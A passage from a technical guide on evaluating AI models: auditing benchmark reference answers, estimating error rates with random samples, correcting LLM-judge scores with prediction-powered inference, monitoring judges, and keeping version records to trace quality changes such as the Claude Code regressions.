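The review by Vaghasiya and colleagues shows how much it matters to check passes as well as failures. Their experts reviewed both on 112 tasks from a customer-service benchmark and disagreed with 11 official verdicts. Eight failures should have been passes, and three passes should have been failures. In one of those three, a customer wanted to return two orders, and the agent transferred the conversation to a human without starting either return. The agent passed because the database was unchanged, which matched the expected final state. Correcting all 11 verdicts raises the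 score by five tasks, or 4.5 percentage points, whereas correcting only the failures raises it by eight tasks, or 7.1 points.

Checking failures still finds faulty references with the least effort. Guo ran 66 image classifiers on ImageNet and looked at the images that all of them got wrong. The labels on 61% of those images were wrong, compared with 11.1% overall. Using 61% as the error rate of the whole collection would overstate that rate by a factor of more than five.

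Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use a more refined signal. Stronger models normally answer a question correctly more often than weaker ones, so if the stronger models are the ones that miss it, the reference is probably wrong. For each question, Land and Bikel fit two curves to the results of 114 models. One curve assumes that an extremely strong model would always match the reference, and the other assumes that it never would. The better the second curve fits than the first, the more suspicious the question.

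A strong language model that weighed several other models' opinions judged that 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions had a wrong reference answer. The method flagged 874 of about 19,000 questions, and 81% of these had a wrong reference answer or no single best answer. Only 3% of the questions it didn't flag had either fault, but that is about 550 questions, or roughly four in ten of all the faulty ones.

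Zhang found errors mainly by checking questions that one system had answered confidently but received no credit for. That led to 106 changes in a test of 1,082 questions. Zhang acknowledges that the test's overall error rate remains unknown, because only a random sample could establish it.

### Adding a random sample

A sound audit combines a targeted search with a random sample. Suppose the shop also keeps a fixed test of 500 questions, and the assistant passes 440 of them, a score of 88.0%. The returns department rechecks all 60 failures and a random 88 of the 440 passes. It finds that 17 of the failures were correct replies and one of the 88 passes was wrong.

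The sample covered one pass in five, so the wrong pass represents about five:

estimated correct replies = 440 + 17 − 5 = 452, or 90.4%

If the shop had checked only the failures, it would have reported 457 correct replies, or 91.4%.

One error in 88 passes gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. The true share of wrong passes could be as high as about 6%, or 27 of the 440, which would put the corrected score at 86.0%. The shop can narrow the range by checking more passes. It can also investigate what caused the error and look for other replies with the same fault.

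A team can check an audit's own labels in the same way. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) examines 1,400 tasks from a security benchmark and labels each with the type of fault found, if any. Reviewers then rechecked 90 of the tasks without seeing their labels, sampling more heavily from the fault categories but including 40 tasks with no recorded fault. They changed two labels, both in a category of 149 tasks from which they had sampled 25. Weighting by the size of the category gives about 12 wrong labels, or 0.85% of all 1,400, whereas dividing 2 by 90 ignores the uneven sampling and gives 2.2%. They found no missed faults among the 40 tasks, but by the rule of three, the rate of missed faults among all tasks with no recorded fault could still be as high as about 7%.

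*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) combines the targeted search and the random sample in a single procedure. A program predicts where errors are likely and sends more of those records to experts, but every unreviewed record keeps some chance of selection. Inverse-probability weighting then keeps the estimated error rate unbiased, even if the predictions are poor. The researchers tested the method on 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya, aiming to estimate the share of wrong species labels to within two percentage points. It typically needed 603 expert reviews, compared with 4,021 for an earlier method that also allows the auditor to stop at any time. A simple random sample of fixed size would need about 1,481, and its confidence interval would be less rigorous. Most teams won't need this method for a few hundred reference answers.

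Random samples give comparable error rates only if auditors agree on what an error is. Published error rates for BIRD, a benchmark in which models translate questions into database queries, range from 7% to over 50%. *SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) attributes the spread to differences in methods and definitions. Its check of 200 random tasks found errors in 68, or 34% (95% interval about 27% to 41%). BIRD's maintainers had released a corrected version in November 2025, but 47 of the 68 errors were still in it. A team should therefore decide before an audit whether an ambiguous question counts as an error, and sample again after making corrections.

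### When corrections change a ranking

Correcting references can also change which system looks best. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (January 2026) audited BIRD and a similar benchmark, Spider 2.0-Snow. They found errors in 52.8% of a 498-task subset of BIRD and in 62.8% of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow tasks with public answers. Some errors came from gaps in general knowledge. For example, one annotator took "K-12", the American term for schooling from kindergarten to grade 12, to mean grades 1 to 12.

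The team then took 100 random BIRD tasks, corrected 48 of them, and ran 16 AI agents on both versions. Agents moved by up to nine places in the ranking. One called CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first, while the previous leader fell to seventh. The correlation between the old and new rankings was only 0.32, where 1 means identical. Before correction, the ranking on these 100 tasks had correlated at 0.85 with the ranking on the full set, so the sample was not especially unusual.

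Guo's study, published in November, gives a very different result for ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark made of images that an earlier model had failed to recognise. Guo rescored 103 models on its ImageNet portion, accepting only objects that people had found in each image. The best model's accuracy rose from 64.3% to 65.3%, and no model in the top ten moved more than two places. The Kendall correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.93. The database study used Spearman's correlation, but Kendall's usually gives a lower value on the same data, so the choice of statistic doesn't explain the difference between the two results.

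The corrections changed many individual verdicts in both studies. For the average database agent, 16.4 of 100 verdicts changed from wrong to right and 8.0 from right to wrong. For the best image model, 26% of the wrong verdicts became right and 13% of the right ones became wrong, so about 18 verdicts in 100 changed. The effect on rankings differed because the net gains were spread more evenly among the image models than among the database agents. One system overtakes another only if its net gain exceeds the other's by more than the gap between their scores. Among the database agents, net changes ranged from a loss of four points to a gain of 19. The image rankings held because corrections changed most models' scores by similar amounts, relative to the gaps between them.

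Several features of the studies probably contributed, though neither team tested them. Some database agents repeated the annotators' mistakes and others didn't. For example, the reference queries for several tasks counted duplicate records twice. Correcting this raised CHESS's score, but another agent had made the same mistake and lost marks on two tasks. The agents were also tested on 100 tasks, so each task was worth a full percentage point and agents with similar scores could easily swap places, whereas Guo's comparison used 4,767 images. Jin and colleagues also rewrote some questions as well as the answers. The ranking with only the answers corrected had a correlation of 0.59 with the fully corrected ranking, so part of the change came from the new wording.

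A shop that compares two versions of its assistant is in a similar position. If both versions give the same outdated answers, correcting the references lowers both scores without changing their ranking. If only one version answers according to the new policy, the correction may reverse the ranking.

### From a dispute to a new version

Anyone who suspects that a reference answer is wrong, whether a grader, an auditor or a customer-service employee, starts the correction by opening a dispute that records the question, the suspected error and the evidence. Graders keep using the existing reference until someone resolves the dispute. Otherwise, they might grade half of a round against one answer and half against another.

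An expert should then answer the question from the original source without seeing the reference, the assistant's reply or the argument in the dispute. Seeing someone else's reasoning makes it easy to repeat their mistake. *PaperAnchor* (2026) studied numbers that AI models add to research papers. Its first auditors could read the writing model's account of how it had calculated each number. When other auditors rechecked the contested cases without those accounts, they disagreed with 17 of the 40 errors that the first group had reported. In about ten of these, the first auditor had followed an account in which the model calculated a different quantity. The auditors were AI models, so the size of the effect may differ for people. OpenAI also had its engineers judge each SWE-Bench Pro task before they saw the automated analysis.

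If two experts disagree, the team can settle it the way it settles disagreements between graders. If the experts conclude that several answers are valid, the team can list them all or reword the question so that only one fits. Zhang reworded 38 questions for reasons like these, and removed ten others because the test included the wrong document.

Adding an answer is riskier than replacing one. In Guo's study, a more lenient scoring method accepted both the objects people had found in each image and the original labels. The best model's accuracy then rose by eight points instead of one, because models still got credit for wrong original labels. Zhang warns that a wrong answer added to the reference by mistake will go on being accepted without anyone noticing. A team should therefore add an alternative only if an expert has confirmed that it is correct, and delete the old answer if it is wrong.

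Each decision goes into a dated change record with the old answer, the new answer, the evidence, the reason and the approver's name. Zhang published such a record for all 106 changes, usually with a quotation from the relevant page or the calculation that settles the question, so readers can challenge individual decisions. The record also needs the date the new answer takes effect. If someone mistyped the return period, the correction applies to every earlier reply, but if the shop changed the period on 1 March, replies from February should still be graded against the old answer.

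The corrected set gets a new version number, and every score should carry the number of the version that produced it. Zhang states that scores on the corrected test are not comparable with those published for the original, partly because the scoring method changed as well. (Linking scores across versions of a test is a matter for a later section.)

Finally, the team rescores the stored outputs against the new version. In the shop's audit, all 17 correct failures and the one wrong pass concerned the return period, which the shop had cut from 30 days to 14 before the test without updating its references. The staff find that 24 of the 500 questions depend on that period. They correct all 24 references and regrade the stored replies:

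| Stored replies | Passes with "30 days" as reference | Passes with "14 days" as reference |
|---|---|---|
| 17 replies that give 14 days | 0 | 17 |
| 5 replies that give 30 days | 5 | 0 |
| 2 replies that give another period | 0 | 0 |
| 476 replies on other matters | 435 | 435 |
| All 500 replies | 440 (88.0%) | 452 (90.4%) |

The score rises by 2.4 points although the assistant's replies are the same. The team should report the changes in both directions, because 12 extra passes could come from 12 changed verdicts or from many more. Here 22 verdicts changed, 17 from fail to pass and 5 from pass to fail. In *LiveSearch*, a DeepSeek model's total stayed the same even though it gained six correct answers on questions whose references had changed and lost six on questions whose references were the same at the start and the end.

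Rescoring a stored reply works only if the wording of the question hasn't changed. If the team has reworded the question, the assistant has to answer it again. The graders should also regrade the affected replies mixed with some unaffected ones, to reveal any change in how strictly they grade.

The old verdicts should stay on file. Vaghasiya and colleagues stored the experts' verdicts separately from the official ones, so anyone can recalculate either score. If the shop's assistant passes 450 of the 500 questions (90.0%) at the next test, it will seem to have improved by two points on the published 88.0%, but it will have passed two fewer questions than in the rescored baseline of 90.4%.

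## Combining human grades with an automatic judge

Even with steady graders and sound reference answers, people can grade only a small share of the outputs. An automatic judge can score all of them, but scoring more outputs doesn't remove its systematic mistakes. If the judge passes too many bad answers, its estimate of the pass rate will be wrong, even if it is very precise.

Prediction-powered inference combines the two kinds of score. The judge scores a large set of outputs, people grade a small random sample of the same traffic, and the outputs that both scored show how lenient or strict the judge is on average:

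estimated pass rate = judge's pass rate on the large set + (human pass rate − judge's pass rate) on the outputs both scored

The name dates from 2023, but the formula is the same as the difference estimator from survey statistics, as Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *No Free Lunch*.

### What 10,000 judge scores add to 300 human grades

Suppose an automatic judge passes 94% of 10,000 answers from one month. On a random 300 that people also grade, the judge passes 95% and the people pass 90%. The judge is about five points too lenient, so the estimate for the month is 94 − 5 = 89%. This is one point below the people's 90% because the 300 answers were probably slightly better than the month as a whole, given the judge's higher pass rate on them.

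The precision of the estimate depends on how often the judge and the graders disagree about individual answers:

| | People pass | People fail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 267 | 18 |
| Judge fails | 3 | 12 |

The human-minus-judge difference is −1 for 6% of the answers, +1 for 1%, and 0 for the rest. Its variance is 0.07 − 0.05² = 0.0675. With *n* answers scored by both and *N* scored by the judge:

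standard error = √( 0.0675/*n* + 0.94 × 0.06/*N* )

This comes to about 1.5 points, compared with 1.7 from the 300 human grades alone. The effective sample size is the number of human grades that would give the same precision without a judge. Merad, Martinon and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, define it as:

effective sample size = *n* × (variance of the human-only estimate) / (variance of the combined estimate)

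Here it is about 390, so 10,000 judge scores do the work of 90 extra human grades.

The gain is small because the judge caught only 12 of the 30 bad answers. It agreed with the graders on 93% of answers, but most of those were easy passes. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the five-point correction, which is estimated from 21 disagreements. Having the judge score a million answers would raise the effective sample size only to about 400.

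A better judge helps far more. If it wrongly passed 2% of answers instead of 6%, the standard error would fall to 1.0 points, making the estimate from 300 human grades as precise as one from about 830 human grades alone. A judge that wrongly passed 7% and wrongly failed 4% would still agree with people on 89% of answers, but the standard error would rise to 1.9 points, and the team would do better to ignore it.

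### Tuning the weight on the judge

The tuned version, often called PPI++, reduces that risk by giving the judge's scores a weight λ:

estimated pass rate = human pass rate + λ × (judge's pass rate on the large set − judge's pass rate on the outputs both scored)

λ = covariance of human and judge scores / ( (1 + *n*/*N*) × variance of judge scores )

Setting the weight λ to 1 gives the basic method, and setting it to 0 leaves out the judge's scores. In the example, the covariance is 0.89 − 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.035 and the variance of the judge's scores is 0.0475, so λ is about 0.72. The estimate becomes 89.3%, with an effective sample size of about 416.

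A team can forecast the gain from ρ, the correlation between the judge's scores and people's. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives this formula, in which *N* is the total number of outputs:

effective sample size = *n* / ( 1 − ρ² × (1 − *n*/*N*) )

In simulations, Arawjo found worthwhile gains once ρ² reached about 0.4, and advises against using a judge with a ρ² below 0.2. The judge in the example has a ρ² of 0.29. If its ρ² were 0.8, the same 300 human grades would give an estimate as precise as about 1,340 human grades would without the judge.

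Merad and colleagues tested the method on 568 conversations that experts had labeled safe or risky. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, labeled about 65.5% of them risky, compared with 52.5% for the experts, and its ρ² was about 0.35. Combining its verdicts with 100 expert labels gave estimates as precise as those from 143 to 157 expert labels alone. Estimates from the judge alone had narrower intervals, but those intervals rarely contained the true rate.

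The correction is needed even when the judge agrees closely with people. Arawjo simulated comparisons with no real difference between the systems. In one setting, uncorrected pass-or-fail scores from a judge with a kappa of 0.81 produced a false "significant" difference about 37% of the time. A judge can agree with people on most outputs and still favour one system, for instance because its answers are longer.

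### Small samples

The tuned weight is also an estimate, and the estimate is poor when the sample is small. If a judge's scores are pure noise, the best weight is zero, but the estimated weight will rarely be exactly that, so some of the noise enters the result. Mani and colleagues showed that, for normally distributed scores, tuning improves on human grades alone only if the correlation between the judge's scores and the human grades exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2). This threshold is 0.06 for 300 human grades, which almost any usable judge exceeds, and 0.24 for 20.

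The usual formula always makes the tuned confidence interval narrower than the human-only one, even when the tuned estimate's real error is larger. On a protein dataset where predictions and true labels had a correlation of 0.81, tuned intervals from 20 labels contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than intervals from the labels alone. Mani and colleagues recommend cross-fitting, which estimates the weight on one half of the sample, applies it to the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. This removes the bias, but it raises the required correlation for 20 grades to 0.35.

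Merad and colleagues suggest at least 50 human grades in each batch or stratum before relying on the standard intervals. For smaller samples they offer a bootstrap, which estimates the error by redrawing from the sample many times. Arawjo aims for at least 30 grades, reports no results from fewer than 15, and found ordinary bootstrap intervals overconfident in nearly every test with fewer than 100 items. A bootstrap may therefore work poorly for very small samples.

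When most outputs pass, the number of failures matters more than any of these minimums. At a 90% pass rate, 30 random answers contain three failures on average, which is too few to estimate how often the judge misses them. A team with 300 grades can correct its overall score but may not be able to correct ten strata separately.

### When the correction stops being valid

The human grades must come from a random sample with known selection probabilities. If some outputs were more likely to be selected than others, each human-minus-judge difference should be weighted by the inverse of that output's selection probability. As with rechecking graders' work, having people check only the outputs the judge failed would bias the estimate upward, here to about 95% instead of 89%.

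The sample must also come from the same traffic as the scores it corrects. Merad and colleagues say teams break this condition most often, typically by using human labels from an earlier period. Suppose the judge overrates routine answers by 2.5 points and refund disputes by 15. When disputes make up 20% of questions, the right correction is 5 points. If their share grows to 32%, the right correction is 6.5 points, and a shop that still subtracts 5 will report a pass rate 1.5 points too high. A separate correction for each kind of question would handle this shift, but it could still be wrong for a new version of the assistant, which may make mistakes that the judge misses more often within each kind.

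Small edits to the judge's prompt can also change its grades. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied the worked examples in a judge's prompt. Examples mostly marked "yes" made the judge more lenient without improving its agreement with people, but examples mostly marked "no" did not make it correspondingly stricter.

A team that changes its automatic judge can keep its human grades. It runs the new judge on both the human-graded sample and the large set, then recalculates the correction. If the assistant changes, the team needs new human grades because the existing ones were given to the old assistant's answers.

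The team should also keep the correction sample away from anyone improving the judge. Arawjo warns that even reading the disagreements and adjusting the prompt fits the judge to those outputs. The judge will then look more accurate on them than on the rest, and the correction will be too small.

### Correcting by the judge's error rates

An older method, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening, uses the judge's error rates. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge passes, here 267 of 270, or 98.9%. Specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails, here 12 of 30, or 40%.

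estimated pass rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The denominator, known as Youden's *J*, is 0.39 in the example, and the estimate is 87.4%. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this method is equivalent to the tuned formula with λ set to 1/*J*. The four ways of using the same data can therefore go in one table:

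| Method | λ | Estimate | Standard error (points) | Equivalent human grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human grades alone | 0 | 90.0% | 1.7 | 300 |
| Tuned | 0.72 | 89.3% | 1.5 | 416 |
| Basic prediction-powered | 1 | 89.0% | 1.5 | 390 |
| Error rates | 2.57 | 87.4% | 2.8 | 115 |

The error-rate method turns the one-point gap between the judge's two pass rates into a 2.6-point adjustment and also magnifies the sampling error. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, this method is never more precise than basic prediction-powered inference. They also estimated how often people preferred one chatbot to another, using human verdicts on a tenth of 414 to 494 comparisons. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with the error-rate method and 27 to 30 points wide with the tuned method.

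Error rates are useful because a team may be able to reuse them. Suppose the assistant's true pass rate falls from 90% to 80%, while the judge still passes 98.9% of good answers and fails 40% of bad ones. The judge's pass rate falls only from 95% to 91.1%. Correcting the new score with the old error rates gives the true 80%, whereas subtracting the original five-point gap between the judge's pass rate and the true one gives 86%.

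This works only if the judge has the same error rates on the new answers as on the old ones, and dividing by a small *J* magnifies any mismatch. Fiedler compared two language models on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, where Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5's. One judge, Mistral Large, had a *J* of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. With one set of error rates for both models, the method put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind. With separate error rates, the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead, too wide to be useful. Tuned prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma ahead, but overestimated the gap at 15 points.

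Checking that *J* is similar for both models is sensible, but it doesn't prove that shared error rates are safe to use. In mathematics, the intervals for the difference in *J* included zero and the two models were almost equally accurate. Yet with shared error rates and Mistral Large as judge, Gemma still came out 8.9 points behind, and the interval excluded zero. A team that must grade outputs from each version to verify the error rates loses most of the saving, so it may as well use those grades in the tuned method.

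### Judges that disagree with themselves

An automatic judge may also give different verdicts on the same output. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open-weight models three times each with unchanged prompts and settings. When the models picked the better of two chatbot conversations or called a tie, the most consistent, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. On the yes-or-no question of whether a summary was faithful to an article, Krippendorff's alpha between runs ranged from 0.33 for Llama 3.1 to 0.79 for Qwen 3. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that one judge's probability of giving a particular verdict was between 0.2 and 0.8 for 43% of the pairs it compared. Newer judges may be more consistent, and a team can check its own by running it twice on the same outputs.

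Taking the majority verdict of three runs helped somewhat. On the summaries, it raised Qwen 3's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful ones) from 79.4% to 80.6%. Haldar and Hockenmaier also conclude that turning off sampling, which makes a model repeat the same verdict, harms accuracy. The evidence for this is weak, because the losses were 0.2 to 0.7 points, no larger than the typical variation between runs of the same model.

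Random variation in the judge's verdicts doesn't bias a prediction-powered inference estimate as long as the team runs the judge the same way on the human-graded answers and the rest. It does weaken the verdicts' correlation with human grades, which widens the confidence interval. If the team takes a majority of three runs on the 300 human-graded answers but a single run on the other 9,700, the correction measures the error of the majority verdict, not the single-run verdict, and the estimate can be biased.

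### Netflix's weekly check on its judges

Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, describe a programme in which people check the automatic judge every week. Netflix generates short messages that explain a recommendation by comparing the title with something the viewer has watched, and it produced hundreds of thousands of them a week in its online experiments. Three automatic judges, one for each compulsory criterion, pass or fail every message. If a message fails, the system that wrote it receives the judge's reason and tries again, up to three times. More than 75% eventually pass, and Netflix drops the rest.

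Each week, Netflix draws about 300 messages from three strata: those that passed on the first try, those that passed after revision, and those it dropped. The strata stay fixed so that weeks can be compared. The sample favours newer titles, where the judges are most likely to make mistakes. Including dropped messages lets people find ones the judges wrongly rejected. At least three graders review each message, and their majority label becomes the reference answer.

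Netflix then scores the judge and each individual grader against the majority on three measures: the share of bad messages failed, the share of good messages passed, and the share of bad messages failed for the right reason. An alert fires if, on any measure:

judge's score < average grader's score − 2 × standard deviation of the graders' scores

The rule applies to the whole sample and separately to new titles. An alert would start a revision of the judge's rubric, based on a set of human-labelled examples that grows each week. Staff would review the new version before it went live and keep the old one in case they needed to restore it.

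No alert fired during the five-week test, which covered tens of millions of members, so Netflix has tried the automatic revision only offline. Members who saw explanations watched 0.2% more unfamiliar titles than those who saw none, and had 0.3% more sessions in which they found something to play. These results reflect the usefulness of the messages and provide little evidence of the judges' accuracy.

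The graders found problems that the three measures missed. Some messages compared stand-up specials that shared surface-level tags but came from very different cultural contexts, and others met every criterion but read oddly. When such a problem recurs, Netflix's experts revise the guidelines for both graders and judges.

### Why careless graders make the rule easier to pass

Netflix chose a moving threshold so that a judge would not trigger an alert over messages that people also find hard. But careless grading can lower the threshold just as a hard sample can. Suppose three graders score 92%, 90% and 88% at catching bad messages. Their average is 90% and the standard deviation is 2 points, so the judge must reach 86%. If one grader is careless and the scores are 95%, 95% and 75%, the average falls only to 88%, but the standard deviation rises to 11.5 points. The judge then needs just 65%,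 so it could miss a third of the bad messages and still pass.

The rule can also become easier when all the graders are equally careless. Take a judge that is right about 90% of messages, in a sample of 300 of which half are bad, with everyone's errors independent:

| Accuracy of each grader | Average grader's match with the majority | Judge must reach about | Judge's match with the majority | Alert? |
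|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 92% | 89% | Yes |
| 80% | 84% | 78% | 82% | No |

The judge is the same in both rows. The rule puts the judge at a disadvantage because each grader's own vote counts toward the majority. A grader who is right 80% of the time matches the majority on 84% of messages, while an equally accurate judge matches it on only 74%. The standard deviation of three scores is also unstable. If the graders happen to have very similar scores, the threshold is just below their average and a good judge may trigger an alert.

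Five weeks without an alert are therefore weak evidence that the judges stayed accurate. Kong and colleagues publish neither the weekly scores nor the spread between graders, so readers can't tell how low the threshold was. A team that copies the design should also hold the judges to a fixed minimum, such as catching 85% of bad outputs in a set that experts have checked. The team can also run a deliberately lenient judge on a past week's sample to see whether the alert fires.

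## Recording exactly which system was graded

Suppose the shop's graders, rubric and reference answers held steady, and sampling luck can't explain the drop from 90% to 87%. The most likely cause is then a change in the assistant itself. It could have changed even if, as its engineers say, they have used the same model since January, because its answers also depend on the shop's instructions to the model, the settings, the documents it retrieves and the software that connects these parts. The provider can also change what it delivers without changing the model's name.

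### Snapshots and aliases

A snapshot is a model name meant to refer to one fixed version, and an alias is a name whose model the provider may replace. The two can look alike. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that model, while "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a snapshot. OpenAI's "chat-latest" is clearly an alias, and OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists four updates to the model behind it between late June and late November.

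A service can change even when its model snapshot stays the same. Anthropic promises not to change a snapshot's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, but the request router, safety filters and sampling logic around the model can change, which sometimes alters its behaviour slightly. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding fault in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it had released three days earlier. The names stayed the same, and OpenAI advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. A shop whose customers send photographs of damaged kettles could have seen its score rise that week without changing anything itself.

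Even the provider can have trouble finding such faults. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's account of three infrastructure bugs that intermittently degraded Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, in part because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of change that customers can easily confuse. In "version drift", the provider changes how it delivers the same model. In "product drift", the provider replaces or withdraws the model behind the name. Google replaced a model in this way on 8 October 2026, when it began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. Google announced the switch in a changelog, but nothing in the model's responses revealed it.

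Facchini also tested whether a snapshot stays the same. The prompts asked models whether to invest in a startup, and how much, and varied only the founder's name and university. Facchini sent 5,400 requests to OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 in September 2025 and another 5,400 a year later. The two prompt files were identical to the byte, so the wording can't explain any difference in the responses.

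Even so, the model's preferences had changed. Founders from elite universities still received more money, but their advantage shrank from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and an advantage of 0.30 for French names disappeared. No single effect passed the strictest test, so the evidence for a change comes from a joint test of all nine effects (p = 0.005). Most of the effects moved much less over the next five weeks, which makes ordinary variation between runs a less likely explanation. But Facchini repeated each run only once, so the size of that variation is uncertain.

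Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether it changed the service or replaced the model. Facchini's records add to the doubt because in 2025 the program didn't store the model name returned with each answer. It did in 2026, but a matching name doesn't prove that the system stayed the same. Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite universities rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in five weeks while the returned name didn't change.

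Customers may also get little warning of a replacement. The notice periods in the six companies' documents range from none to six months. In the two cases Facchini could check, the company had stated six months' notice and gave three. A team that grades monthly would have had about three rounds to compare the old model with its successor.

### What goes into a version record

A version record describes the system, test, rubric and graders that produced a result. The table shows the shop's record for April, with an invented model name. If an entry matches March's, the shop can rule out the cause listed in the last column.

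| Field | Entry for April's round | What a match with March rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Shop requested "lark-2-2026-01-15"; provider returned that name with all 300 answers | A switch to a model with another name |
| System prompt | Version 14, full text and hash | New wording in the shop's instructions |
| Settings | Reasoning effort medium; temperature 0.7 | A change in how long the model reasons or how much its answers vary |
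| Tools | Order lookup 3.1; refund calculator 2.0 | A new fault in a tool's code |
| Retrieved documents | Daily copies of the help pages; passages stored with each answer | Different policy pages behind the answers |
| Software build | 2.8.1 until 16 April; 2.8.2 from 17 April | A change in the shop's own code |
| Test | 300 random answers from April's log, script version 5; reference answers version 7 | A new sampling method or new reference answers |
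| Rubric | Version 3 | A new or reworded criterion |
| Graders | A and B, 150 answers each, assigned at random | A change of staff |
| Dates | Answers from 1 to 30 April; grading from 1 to 5 May | Nothing alone, but the dates link answers to policies and updates |

The system prompt contains the standing instructions that the shop's software sends to the model with each customer's question. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the code. Reasoning effort controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers, and temperature controls how random its word choices are. The shop should record the actual values, because an entry such as "default" will stay the same even if someone changes the default.

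April's entries for grader and build differ from March's, when grader A did all the grading and the shop used only build 2.8.1. Because the shop stores the build number with each answer, it can split April's round at the change of build on 17 April. Of the 160 answers before the change, 144 passed (90%). Of the 140 after it, 117 passed (83.6%).

That pattern points to the new build. A and B graded random shares of both groups, so a difference in their severity shouldn't produce the gap. But the gap of 6.4 points has a standard error of 3.9, so luck could still account for it. The record gives the engineers a place to start. To find out whether the build is at fault, they can have both builds answer the same questions. (When the shop changes the test or the rubric on purpose, it needs a bridging run, which the next section covers.)

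An automatic judge needs the same entries in the record as the assistant, including the full text of its prompt. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) had language models label business texts. Design choices such as the prompt's wording and the model shifted the results by 12 to 85 percentage points.

### Three changes to Claude Code

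In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the models. The changes also affected two related products, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, but not the API, which other companies' software uses to call the models directly.

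| In effect | Change | Models | Field in a version record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Default reasoning effort of medium instead of high | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Settings |
| 26 March to 10 April | A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Software build |
| 16 to 20 April | An instruction to write less | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | System prompt |

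The first change lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium, because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much less delay on most tasks. A message in the product explained the new default, and most users kept it, but many found that Claude Code seemed less intelligent.

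The second change was supposed to make sessions that had been idle for more than an hour cheaper to resume by deleting the model's old reasoning once. A bug made the software delete it again at every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier steps, and users saw it repeat itself and make odd choices.

At first, neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its staff's own use of the product reproduced the problems. The changes affected different users on different dates, so together they looked like a vague, inconsistent decline, and the early complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual ones. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them, a change in how the product displayed the model's reasoning, hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the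 public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

The third change added an instruction to the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, Anthropic used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure each one's effect. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

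Anthropic doesn't give the number of evaluations in the broader set or a margin of error. With enough evaluations, one of them will show a small drop by chance. Two models showed the same drop, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but a 3% drop on one test doesn't measure how much worse the product became for users.

A version record would have helped most in separating sessions by date. A random sample of March's sessions would have mixed those from three days before any change, 22 days of lower effort, and six days with both lower effort and the bug. With the settings and build stored for each session, a team could have compared those periods instead of averaging them. Records of Anthropic's internal tests would also have shown where staff were using a different build from the public one. Anthropic has since said more of its staff will use the public build.

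The record would have shown a new build number on 26 March, as it does after any update, but not the bug that made the new code delete too much. Graders could have seen the bug's effect only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. If one session in 20 has such a break, a random sample of 300 contains about 15. Companies that used Claude Code would have known even less, because Anthropic writes that product's system prompt. They could have recorded the build number and the effort setting, but a line added to the prompt would have looked to them like any other update.

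### Lost ability or changed behaviour

Disputes about whether a model has become worse go back at least to 2023. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. One test asked whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The prompt told the models to think step by step. GPT-4 did so in March, with answers averaging 638 characters, but in June it usually just answered "No", and the average fell to four characters.

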